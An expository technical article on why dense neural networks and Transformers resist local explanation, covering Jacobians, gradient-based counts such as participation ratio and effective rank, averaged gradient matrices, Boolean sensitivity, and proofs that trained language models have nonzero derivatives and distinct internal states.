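# Why dense neural networks resist local explanation, and what their gradients can show

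## Dense networks, Jacobians and the three kinds of local explanation

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into another, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. Training sets the function's adjustable numbers, often billions of them, and no engineer decides what each one is for. So anyone who wants to know why a network produced a certain output has to work it out afterwards. To do this, researchers usually look for a local explanation, an account of a small piece of the network or its behaviour that a person can understand and check.

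Dense networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, are hard to explain in terms of small parts. A small change to almost any input changes the output at least slightly. Some researchers conclude that these networks have no such explanation. Others take derivatives of the output, find that a few inputs or components account for most of the effect, and conclude that they have found a working part. Judging either conclusion takes a little calculus and some care with the word "local", which has at least three meanings.

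### Fully connected networks and Transformers

The simplest dense network is the fully connected network, which alternates two operations. It multiplies the list of inputs by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result, so that every result is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant. Then it applies a nonlinear function to each result separately. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers that come out form a layer, each number in it is the value of one unit, and the next layer repeats both operations on them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes a network of $L$ layers as

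$$f(x) = \sigma_L(W_L\,\sigma_{L-1}(\cdots \sigma_1(W_1x+b_1)\cdots)+b_L),$$

where the $W$s are the weight matrices, the $b$s are the constants and the $\sigma$s are the nonlinear functions. The formula runs from the inside out, starting with $W_1x+b_1$. Without the nonlinear functions the matrices would multiply out into a single matrix, and the whole network would be no more than one set of weighted sums. The network is dense because the matrices are full: each unit of a layer reads every unit of the layer before it. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units each have a million weights between them.

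The Transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position. Attention lets the positions influence one another, which a fully connected network applied to each position separately can't do. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes the steps. An attention head multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to mix the values. The layer adds the mixture to the position's vector, and a small fully connected network then processes each position separately. Unlike the weights in a fully connected layer,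 which stay fixed after training, attention weights depend on the input, so the mixture changes from one sentence to the next. A Transformer is dense if each position can draw on every position available to it, which in most language models means itself and everything earlier in the text.

### Gradients and Jacobians

In a network with a single output $y$, the partial derivative of $y$ with respect to one input is the rate at which $y$ changes when that input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these rates, one for each input. A network with several outputs has a gradient for each output, and the Jacobian is the matrix whose rows are these gradients. With $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, the Jacobian has $m$ rows and $n$ columns.

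A network with two inputs and two hidden units (the units between input and output) is small enough to work through by hand. Let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + 3h_2.$$

At the input $(2, 1)$ the two weighted sums are 5 and 1. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone and $y = 5 + 3 \times 1 = 8$. The slope of ReLU is 1 for positive numbers, which makes the Jacobian of the hidden layer equal to its weight matrix:

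$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The chain rule, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives in its general form, adds up the effects along every path from each input to the output. The input $x_1$ affects $y$ through $h_1$ at a rate of $1 \times 2$ and through $h_2$ at a rate of $3 \times 1$, for a total of 5. For $x_2$ the sum is $1 \times 1 + 3 \times (-1) = -2$, so the gradient is $(5, -2)$. Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.1 changes the hidden units to 5.1 and 0.9 and lowers $y$ from 8 to 7.8, matching the slope of $-2$.

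At the input $(1, 2)$, the weighted sums are 4 and $-1$, so ReLU sets the second hidden unit to zero. ReLU's slope at $-1$ is also zero, so the second row of the hidden layer's Jacobian is zero and the network's gradient is $(2, 1)$. Raising $x_2$ now increases the output, whereas it decreased the output at the first input, even though the weights are the same.

For any network of this shape the calculation comes to

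$$J(x) = W_2\,D(x)\,W_1,$$

where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of the nonlinear function at each hidden unit. Each extra layer adds another weight matrix and another set of slopes to the product. The weights are the same everywhere and the slopes are not, so a Jacobian always belongs to a particular input. How far from that input it stays accurate depends on the network. Starting from $(2, 1)$ and raising $x_2$ by 2, the gradient predicts an output of 4. The true output is 7, because the second hidden unit switches off once $x_2$ passes $x_1$.

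A Jacobian can also be computed from a middle layer instead of the network's inputs. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) analyses a tool for language models that takes Jacobians from a middle layer to the final one, averages them, and uses the average to translate the model's intermediate state into words. The paper warns that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. In the toy network, for example, the average of the slopes $(5, -2)$ and $(2, 1)$ is $(3.5, -0.5)$, which is not the slope at either input.

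### Three meanings of "local"

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of local explanation. An instance-local explanation is valid only near one input. A structure-local explanation covers one part of a network and is meant to be combined with explanations of the other parts. The paper leaves out a third common kind, the coordinate-local explanation, which mentions only a few of the input coordinates.

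**Instance-local.** Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, give an example from engineering. A small network predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients and its age, and for one sample it predicts low strength. To explain why, they pick a nearby reference point $\tilde{x}$ where the output is zero, and approximate the network around it by a straight-line formula:

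$$f(x) \approx \sum_i [\nabla f(\tilde{x})]_i\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one input. A contribution is large only if the input differs from its reference value and the output is sensitive to that input. For this sample, too little cement and too low an age lowered the prediction, and a large amount of blast furnace slag partly offset this. The explanation could be different for another batch of concrete, even with the same network. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) formally defines a local explanation as a simple model that closely matches the network on a ball of some radius around the chosen input.

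That requirement doesn't limit how many inputs the explanation mentions. The concrete explanation scores every ingredient, which is manageable for a recipe. But VGG-16, an image classifier, takes in 50,176 pixels, so the same method would produce 50,176 scores.

**Coordinate-local.** Suppose a bank's model uses thirty facts about each applicant and rejects one applicant. The bank might explain the refusal with a rule such as "income below 20,000 and more than two missed payments". Such rules are called anchors, and *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines two measures of their quality. Precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the applicant. Coverage is the chance that a randomly chosen case satisfies the rule. The bank's rule uses only two of the thirty facts, so if its coverage is high, it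 may also describe people very unlike the applicant. A coordinate-local explanation can therefore apply well beyond the neighbourhood of one input.

**Structure-local.** Merry and colleagues imagine a model of medical risk, one part of which computes $\beta_1(\text{age} - 50)^2 + \beta_0$, with $\beta_1$ positive. They explain that this part creates a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50, because the slope, $2\beta_1(\text{age} - 50)$, is zero at 50 and the second derivative is positive. This explanation holds for patients of every age, so it is not instance-local. Explaining the model's final output also requires explaining how its parts fit together. If another part computes a risk from blood pressure, the model might add the two risks or multiply them, and Merry and colleagues insist that this step needs its own explanation.

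The age example involves a single input coordinate, but a structure-local explanation can involve all of them. In the toy network, the second hidden unit computes how far $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, and gives zero when it does not. That sentence describes one part of the network, is true for every input and mentions both coordinates. In Transformers, researchers look for structure-local explanations in the form of circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. One known circuit consists of two attention heads that help a model pick up patterns from the text it is given.

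### Two inferences to test

Much of the argument about whether dense networks can be explained moves from one of these meanings to another without saying so.

The fact that a network's output depends on many inputs does not by itself show that the network can't be explained in small parts. If the output responds to nearly all of 50,176 pixels, an explanation that mentions only five of them must leave something out, and derivatives can help measure how much. But ruling out a piece-by-piece explanation, in which each piece may involve every pixel, requires a further reason why wide dependence on the inputs would prevent a division into parts. Calling both kinds of explanation "local" does not supply that reason. Merry and colleagues do conclude that most dense networks are not explainable, but they argue from the lack of natural boundaries inside the network, not from a count of inputs.

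The other inference is from "the gradient is concentrated here" to "the network has a module here", where a module is a part that does an identifiable job and interacts little with the rest. Suppose an analyst takes the gradient of a model's output with respect to the activity of each attention head, and finds that three heads out of several hundred account for most of it. These gradients are slopes around the inputs the analyst happened to try, so they don't establish how the network divides up its work in general. The toy network's gradient changed sign between two neighbouring inputs, so the analyst would at least want to know whether the same three heads stand out on other inputs. The analyst would also need to know how strongly those heads interact with the others.

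Both inferences affect decisions about regulating and auditing AI models. Merry and colleagues offer regulators their test of explainability because they consider the usual standard, "we know it when we see it", impossible to audit. A regulator who accepted the first inference might bar dense networks from uses that require an explanation, or might excuse their developers from providing one. Either decision would rest on a mistake if the inference is bad. An auditor who accepted the second inference might certify that a dangerous ability sits in one removable part of a model when other parts can produce it too.

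Auditors are also starting to get access that makes these questions concrete. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced that four outside organisations would examine its models. One is Goodfire, an interpretability company. According to the passage Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire will place researchers inside OpenAI to analyse model internals.

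How much such access helps seems to depend on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, their number of queries and their access to the audited model's internals. For estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, extra queries and larger auditors mattered more than access to the internals. For detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different input, access to the internals was decisive. Both experiments used small classifiers trained by the researchers, so the results may not carry over to large commercial models. A third experiment, on lie detection, used large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and some access to hidden layers was crucial there too.

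An auditor can have internal evidence about a model without knowing what that evidence supports. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a language model write audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy, using internal readings from a second model. In one version, Yoo deliberately attached readings that belonged to a different passage. Human reviewers still gave 39 of the 60 reports from that version at least four points out of five for correctness, but they also gave the same 39 at least four for misuse of evidence. Only three of the 39 warned that their evidence was weak. The irrelevant readings did little visible damage because the auditing model also had the policy passage and could get the substance right from that alone. The auditor was a fairly small model, and human auditors might have been more suspicious.

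## How to count the inputs an output depends on

Measuring how much a five-pixel explanation of an image classifier leaves out requires a rule for which responses count, since the classifier may respond to most of its pixels only very weakly. Counting every input whose partial derivative isn't zero works badly because the derivatives are almost never exactly zero. The count usually equals the total number of inputs, and tiny disturbances can change it completely. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (Lopes, 2012) explains the same problem for signals such as images and recordings.

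### Gradient coverage

One remedy is to ignore derivatives below a threshold. The resulting count could be called "gradient coverage", but that term has no single standard definition. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses it for how evenly a training set draws on groups of examples, sorted by the gradients they produce.

Other papers use similar counts under different names. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, reports the fraction of feature groups whose normalised attribution (a score for an input's share in the output) exceeds a threshold. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) instead finds the smallest number of tokens that together account for 50% or 90% of a gradient's size.

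The simplest definition is a plain count. The gradient coverage of a function $f$ at an input $x$, with threshold $\tau$, is the number of coordinates whose partial derivative is at least $\tau$ in size:

$$\#\left\{\, i : \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\right| \ge \tau \,\right\}.$$

Dividing by the number of inputs turns it into a fraction.

Suppose a model predicts the price of a house, in thousands of pounds, from its floor area in square metres, its distance from a station in kilometres, its age in years and its number of bedrooms. For one house the gradient is $(3, -40, -0.5, 12)$. An extra square metre adds £3,000, and an extra kilometre takes off £40,000. If someone now records the distance in metres, the second entry shrinks to $-0.04$, because moving a house one metre further away costs only £40. The coverage changes with the threshold and with the unit:

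| Threshold $\tau$ | Coverage, distance in kilometres | Coverage, distance in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 |

Changing an input's unit changes its derivative, even though the house and the model stay the same. To make the entries comparable, an analyst can multiply each derivative by the amount its input typically varies. If houses in the data typically differ by 2 kilometres in distance, that entry becomes 80 whether distance is measured in kilometres or metres, since $40 \times 2 = 0.04 \times 2000$. Pixels cause less trouble because they all share one scale. Expressing the price in pounds instead of thousands of pounds would also make every entry a thousand times larger, but dividing each entry by the total size of the gradient removes that effect.

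Even with sensible units, coverage only describes slopes at one point. In the toy network from earlier, whose hidden units read $2x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, both weighted sums equal $-3$ at the point $(-2, 1)$. Both hidden units are off, the gradient is $(0,0)$, and the coverage is zero at every positive threshold, even though the output depends on both inputs elsewhere. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) proposes a measure called effective complexity that goes beyond slopes. It ranks the inputs by attribution, holds the top few fixed and varies the rest. The effective complexity is the smallest number of fixed inputs that keeps the effect of varying the rest below a chosen tolerance. This takes more computation than coverage and still needs a threshold.

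### The participation ratio

A gradient $g = (g_1, \ldots, g_n)$ also has an effective count that needs no threshold, the participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}(g) = \frac{\left(\sum_i |g_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}.$$

Lopes calls the same quantity numerical sparsity and shows that it never exceeds the number of nonzero entries. The proof takes one line. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that, for any two lists of numbers, the square of the sum of their products is at most the product of their sums of squares. Suppose $k$ entries of $g$ are nonzero. Let one list hold the sizes of those entries and the other hold $k$ ones. Then

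$$\left(\sum_i |g_i|\right)^2 = \left(\sum_{g_i \neq 0} 1 \cdot |g_i|\right)^2 \le k \sum_i g_i^2,$$

and dividing by $\sum_i g_i^2$ gives $\mathrm{PR}(g) \le k$. The two sides are equal only when all the nonzero entries have the same size.

If a gradient has one entry of 10 and nine of 0.1, its entries sum to 10.9 and their squares sum to 100.09, so its participation ratio is $10.9^2 / 100.09 \approx 1.19$. A more evenly spread gradient, with five entries of 2 and five of 1, has a participation ratio of $15^2 / 25 = 9$. Both gradients have ten nonzero entries, but the first has a participation ratio close to that of a gradient with only one.

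Multiplying a whole gradient by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so the unit of the output no longer matters, but the units of the inputs still do. In the house example, the ratio is about 1.76 with distance in kilometres and 1.58 with distance in metres. These values are close, but distance dominates the first gradient and the number of bedrooms dominates the second, a difference that the participation ratio does not show because it does not identify which inputs contribute most to it.

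The ratio can also be much smaller than the number of inputs that matter. Suppose a gradient has one entry of 100 and a hundred entries of 1. The entries sum to 200 and their squares sum to 10,100, so the ratio is $200^2/10{,}100$, just under 4. But the four largest entries sum to only 103. If all the inputs rise by the same small amount, an explanation that mentions only the four inputs with the largest entries misses nearly half of the change in the output.

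An effective count that never falls below the true count would avoid this, but Lopes shows that no useful one exists if it has to vary continuously with the gradient. Every gradient has others arbitrarily close to it that contain no zeros, so a continuous upper bound has to equal $n$ everywhere.

The participation ratio is one of a family of effective counts that Lopes (2015) defines in *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*. The family has an adjustable parameter $q$. Setting $q=0$ gives the plain count of nonzero entries, and $q=2$ gives the participation ratio. Setting $q=1$ gives a count based on entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total divides into shares. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) uses the entropy of the inputs' shares of total attribution to measure how complex an explanation is. For the concentrated ten-entry gradient, the counts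 at $q=0$, $1$ and $2$ are 10, about 1.59 and about 1.19. A larger $q$ gives less weight to small entries, and no choice of $q$ is right for every purpose.

Readers comparing papers also need to check the formula, because definitions of the participation ratio differ. Fernández, Jiménez-Cordero and Paris (2026), in *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov–Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons*, omit the square, so four equal entries score 2 instead of 4. They object that the maximum score depends on the size of the network. Two equal nonzero entries get the same score whether they are the only two entries or two out of sixteen, although the first case is as spread out as possible and the second is fairly concentrated. Their rescaled measure, which runs from 0 for evenly spread to 1 for a single nonzero entry, gives these cases 0 and 0.75. The rescaled measure is better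 for comparing networks of different sizes, but the unscaled count is more useful for deciding how long an explanation has to be, because the reader has two inputs to think about in both cases.

### Coordinates and directions

All of these measures count coordinates, the individual entries of the input. A single neuron shows why that can mislead. It computes $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \cdots + w_nx_n$ is a weighted sum of the inputs and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. By the chain rule,

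$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\,\sigma(w\cdot x) = \sigma'(w \cdot x)\,w_i.$$

If no weight is zero, every partial derivative is nonzero wherever $\sigma$ has a nonzero slope, so the neuron depends on all $n$ coordinates. If the weights are also equal in size, the participation ratio is $n$, the largest value possible. But the neuron responds to only one direction in input space, the direction of $w$. A change to the inputs perpendicular to $w$, however large, doesn't affect the weighted sum, so the output stays the same.

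*Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) gives an example with two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = \exp(0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2)$. The output depends only on the sum $0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$, so after a rotation of the axes, $f$ is a function of one variable. Raising $x_1$ by 0.3 while lowering $x_2$ by 0.7 leaves the output unchanged, because $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$. Starting from the origin, where the output is 1, raising $x_1$ by 0.1 gives 1.0725 and raising $x_2$ by 0.1 gives 1.0305, so an analyst who ranks coordinates would conclude only that both matter and that $x_1$ matters more.

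Whether one direction is simpler than many coordinates depends on the direction. A weighted sum of 50,176 pixels takes 50,176 weights to write down. A few words describe them all if they compute the picture's average brightness, but if they follow no recognisable pattern, knowing that the neuron uses a single direction doesn't help a person much in understanding it.

### The averaged gradient matrix

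Counting the directions an output depends on requires gradients at more than one input. For a function $f$ with a single output, a small step $v$ changes the output by about $\nabla f \cdot v$, where $\nabla f$ is the gradient. This is zero for every step at right angles to the gradient, so at any one input the output appears to depend on at most one direction. Other directions show up only when the gradient points different ways at different inputs.

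Constantine and colleagues therefore average over a region of inputs. They multiply each gradient by itself to form an $n \times n$ matrix, with $g_ig_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and average these matrices:

$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^\top\right].$$

Engineering researchers call the space spanned by this matrix's main directions the active subspace. Machine learning researchers usually call the matrix itself the average gradient outer product, or AGOP.

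The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that it doesn't send to zero. To see why the rank of $C$ counts the directions that $f$ uses, take any direction $v$ of length 1. Then

$$v^\top C\,v = \mathbb{E}\left[(v \cdot \nabla f(x))^2\right],$$

which is the average squared slope of $f$ along $v$. Squares can't cancel, so the average is zero only if the slope along $v$ is zero throughout the region (apart from isolated exceptions with no effect on the average). The directions that $C$ sends to zero are therefore exactly the directions along which $f$ is flat. If $C$ has rank $r$, there are $n - r$ independent flat directions, and $f$ varies only along the $r$ directions at right angles to them. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, give an equivalent condition. A function of rank $r$ is one that first reduces its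 input to $r$ weighted sums and then computes its output from those sums alone.

For the single neuron, every gradient is a multiple of $w$, so $C$ is a multiple of $ww^\top$ and has rank one. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) points out that each diagonal entry of $C$ is the average squared derivative for one input. If no weight is zero, all $n$ diagonal entries are positive, so the diagonal shows that the output depends on all $n$ inputs even though the rank is one.

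For the toy network, averaging over just the two inputs worked through earlier, with gradients $(5,-2)$ and $(2,1)$, gives

$$C = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 25 & -10 \\ -10 & 4\end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 14.5 & -4 \\ -4 & 2.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has rank two, so the network uses two directions, though not equally. The eigenvalues of $C$, the average squared slopes along its main directions, are about 15.7 and 1.3.

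The rank can depend on the region sampled. If an analyst samples only positive inputs with $x_2$ larger than $x_1$, the second hidden unit is always off, the gradient is always $(2,1)$, and the rank drops to one. *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* (2014) notes that changing the probability distribution of the inputs can change the result too. Sample size also limits the rank. A matrix averaged over 1,000 gradients has rank at most 1,000, so a full-rank matrix for 50,176 pixels requires at least 50,176 gradients.

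Rank has the same weakness as a plain count of nonzero entries, because a tiny eigenvalue counts as much as a huge one. In practice, researchers look at the sizes of the eigenvalues, and *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) recommends keeping only those above the largest gap.

The directions in $C$ need not match anything inside the network. Tansley and colleagues consider a network with two hidden units that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. With inputs spread evenly over the four combinations of signs,

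$$C = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rank is two, as it should be. But the direction with the largest eigenvalue is $(1,1)$, an equal mixture of the inputs, whereas each hidden unit depends on only one of them. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which large networks learn to imitate a single neuron. Every network that imitates it exactly has the same rank-one matrix, even if its hidden units don't line up with the neuron's direction. This is because the matrix depends only on the function a network computes, so it is the same for two networks that compute that function in different ways.

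### The effective rank of a Jacobian

With several outputs, even one input can reveal several directions. The Jacobian turns a small change in the inputs into a small change in the outputs. Its singular values $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ measure how strongly it stretches or shrinks changes along a set of input directions at right angles to one another. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank. Putting the singular values into the formula for the participation ratio gives the effective rank:

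$$\frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

At $(2,1)$, the Jacobian of the toy network's hidden layer has singular values of about 2.30 and 1.30, so its effective rank is $13/7 \approx 1.86$, close to the maximum of 2. At $(1,2)$, where the second hidden unit is off, the effective rank is exactly 1. (Some papers use the name for an entropy-based count instead.)

Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, applied this measure to 26 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. To test which encoders keep track of how a scene fits together, they had each one match pictures by which shape was in which position. The two pictures had different colours, so colour gave no help. Encoders with a higher effective rank tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.69. When Chung and Kim applied a version of the same formula to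 the spread of an encoder's outputs over a whole dataset, the correlation was only 0.10. The meaning of an effective count therefore depends on which matrix the formula is applied to.

Chung and Kim estimated the Jacobians' leading singular values from a limited number of random input directions, because the full Jacobians would have been too large to compute. This method can't find more singular values than the number of directions tried. Their figures are suitable for comparing encoders, but they don't count every direction an encoder responds to or show how many pixels each direction involves.

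### Sensitivity for functions of bits

A bit is either 0 or 1, so it can't change by a tiny amount. The nearest thing to a derivative is to flip the bit and see whether the output changes. For a function with a yes-or-no output, the sensitivity at a given input is the number of bits that change the output when flipped one at a time. The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all $2^n$ inputs of $n$ bits. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to outputs that can be any number by adding up the squared changes from each flip, as one might add up the squared entries of a gradient.

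Three standard functions behave very differently under this measure. AND outputs 1 only if every bit is 1. MAJORITY outputs 1 if more than half of the bits are 1. PARITY, in the convention of Kövér and colleagues, outputs 1 if the number of ones is even. The opposite convention reverses every output and leaves the sensitivities alone. With five bits, the values are:

| Function | Sensitivity at 11111 | Sensitivity at 11100 | Average over all 32 inputs |
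|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 5 | 0 | 0.3125 |
| MAJORITY | 0 | 3 | 1.875 |
| PARITY | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 11111, flipping any bit turns AND from 1 to 0. At 11100, no single flip can remove both zeros, so AND stays at 0. MAJORITY doesn't change at 11111, because any flip leaves four ones, which is still a majority. At 11100, flipping any of the three ones loses the majority, while flipping a zero adds to it. PARITY changes with every flip at every input, because each flip switches the number of ones between even and odd.

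The averages move further apart as the number of bits, $n$, grows. PARITY's average sensitivity is always $n$. MAJORITY's grows roughly as the square root of $n$, reaching about 25 for 1,001 bits, because only inputs close to a tie have any sensitivity. AND's is $2n/2^n$, which is practically zero for large $n$.

All three functions nevertheless depend on every bit, since for each bit there is some input where flipping it changes the output. A low average sensitivity therefore doesn't mean that a function uses few bits. A function that copies its first bit and ignores the rest has an average sensitivity of 1, more than three times that of AND on five bits. Sensitivity at a single input can mislead in the same way. AND has a sensitivity of zero at 11100, but flipping the last two bits together changes its output.

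The difference between coordinates and directions applies to bits too. AND, MAJORITY and PARITY each depend only on the number of ones in the input, which is a weighted sum with every weight equal to 1. Each therefore depends on $n$ coordinates and one direction, like the single neuron. AND and MAJORITY need only a single threshold on that sum, while the output of PARITY flips each time the sum goes up by one.

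## Why fully connected networks and Transformers respond to almost every input

A fully connected network uses all of its inputs because its full weight matrices give every input many paths to the output. An input has no effect only if the effects along all its paths add up to exactly zero, and for almost all choices of weights they don't. This explains why nearly every partial derivative is nonzero, but finding how large the derivatives are takes a separate calculation.

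### Why exact zeros are rare

The partial derivatives of the single neuron from earlier are its weights times a slope. If its nonlinear function is tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, the slope is always positive, so the derivative with respect to $x_i$ is zero only if $w_i$ is exactly zero. A weight drawn at random from a bell curve has probability zero of being exactly zero.

The same reasoning works for a whole network $f$ with many layers:

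1. Fix an input $x$ and a coordinate $i$, and treat the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ as a function of the weights.
2. Suppose the nonlinear functions are analytic, which means that near every point they equal a convergent power series. Tanh is analytic, and so is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models. Sums, products, compositions and derivatives of analytic functions are analytic too, so the partial derivative is an analytic function of the weights.
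3. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, in the way that a line has no area.
4. A single example rules out "zero everywhere". Let input $i$ feed one unit in the first layer, let that unit feed one unit in the second, and so on to the output, with every other weight set to zero. The derivative is then a product of weights and slopes, and it is easy to choose weights that make all of them nonzero.
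5. So the derivative is nonzero for almost all weights. Each of the $n$ inputs adds one exceptional set, and $n$ sets without volume still have no volume between them.

A network with random weights therefore has, with probability one, $n$ nonzero partial derivatives at $x$. Mathematicians call a property like this generic. Two paths with effects of 6 and $-6$ cancel exactly, but changing one of their weights by a millionth makes the derivative nonzero again.

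The argument covers any finite list of inputs, such as a dataset, but not every possible input at once, because a derivative that is positive at one input and negative at another passes through zero somewhere in between. The argument doesn't rule out tiny derivatives, since $10^{-30}$ counts as nonzero. It also requires at least one path. In a language model, no path leads from a token back to an earlier position, so those derivatives are zero for every choice of weights and step 4 fails.

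### From random weights to trained language models

Trained weights are not random draws, and training might in principle steer a network onto the exceptional set. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) deals with this problem for the closely related question of whether two different prompts can leave a language model in exactly the same internal state at the last token. The model predicts the next token from that state.

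Their proof follows the steps above. For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, they take the squared distance between the two final states as a function of the weights $\theta$:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2.$$

This function is analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights keep the prompts apart. If the prompts end in different tokens, switching off the network's layers makes each final state equal to the last token's own vector. If the prompts differ only earlier, one attention head can be set to attend almost entirely to the first mismatch. A model with a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum length has finitely many prompts, so the union of these measure-zero sets over all pairs of prompts also has measure zero.

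Training by gradient descent repeatedly replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the training loss and $\eta$ is the step size. The risk is that one step collapses a whole region of weights onto a set with zero volume. With a single weight and the loss $\theta^2$, a step size of 0.5 does this, because $\theta - 0.5 \times 2\theta = 0$ for every starting weight. A step size of 0.25 only halves the weight, so different starting weights stay different. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that this collapse can't happen in their models for step sizes between 0 and 1, because the determinant of the Jacobian of the update is nonzero for almost all weights. A step can stretch and bend a region of weights, but it can't reduce the region's volume to zero. After any finite number of steps from a random start, the probability that two different prompts share a final state is therefore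 still zero.

The one-weight example is adapted from *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025). The paper proves that gradient descent avoids this flattening for almost every step size, including in ReLU networks.

Replacing any one token, however early in the prompt, produces a different prompt and therefore changes the final state. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend this result to the probabilities the model assigns to the next token.

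Nikolaou and colleagues compare whole prompts and do not prove the result for partial derivatives, but their paper contains nearly everything needed for that extension. They show that the final state is jointly analytic in the weights and the tokens' vectors, which gives step 2. An attention head that copies one entry of one token's vector to the last position can serve as the example for step 4. The paper's argument about training works for any set of measure zero, so it applies here unchanged. With probability one, then, the final state has a nonzero derivative with respect to every entry of every token's vector in a given prompt.

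All of this assumes weights with unlimited precision, but computers round them, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They ran 100,000 prompts through six language models and compared about five billion pairs of final states. No pair came within $10^{-6}$, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion further pairs per model.

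Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested how much rounding it takes to make different prompts produce the same internal state, called a collision. Rounding the internal values of Llama and Qwen models to 8 bits produced no collisions, and rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deeper layers. Von Strauss also measured the distance between two prompts' final states per token in which the prompts differ. For the pairs that were hardest to tell apart, this distance shrank as prompts got longer, though the states stayed distinct. Von Strauss's proof about training does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both of which are common in practice.

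### ReLU networks can have gradients of exactly zero

ReLU is not analytic, because no single power series describes both its flat side and its sloped side. A unit that is off usually stays off when its weights change a little, so the weights that give a zero derivative can fill a region. For example, the toy network's gradient was $(0,0)$ at $(-2,1)$, where both weighted sums were $-3$. Small changes to the weights leave both sums negative and the gradient at zero. In their proof, Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar also allow the set of weights for which a ReLU network outputs exactly zero to have volume. Only the boundary of that set has measure zero.

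The probability that every unit in a ReLU layer is off at a given input depends mostly on the layer's width. Suppose the layer has $m$ units with no biases and with random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative. Each unit is off with probability one half, so all of them are off with probability $2^{-m}$. This is a quarter for two units and about $10^{-301}$ for 1,000.

If every unit in a layer is off, that layer blocks every path through the network. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) calls a network dead if this happens for all of its data. Deeper networks are more likely to die. With two units per layer and ten layers, at least one layer is entirely off at a given input about 94% of the time. *Farkas layers* (2019) reports a proof by Lu and colleagues that the probability of a network being dead from the start approaches one as layers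 are added. At realistic widths, however, the probability would get close to one only with an enormous number of layers.

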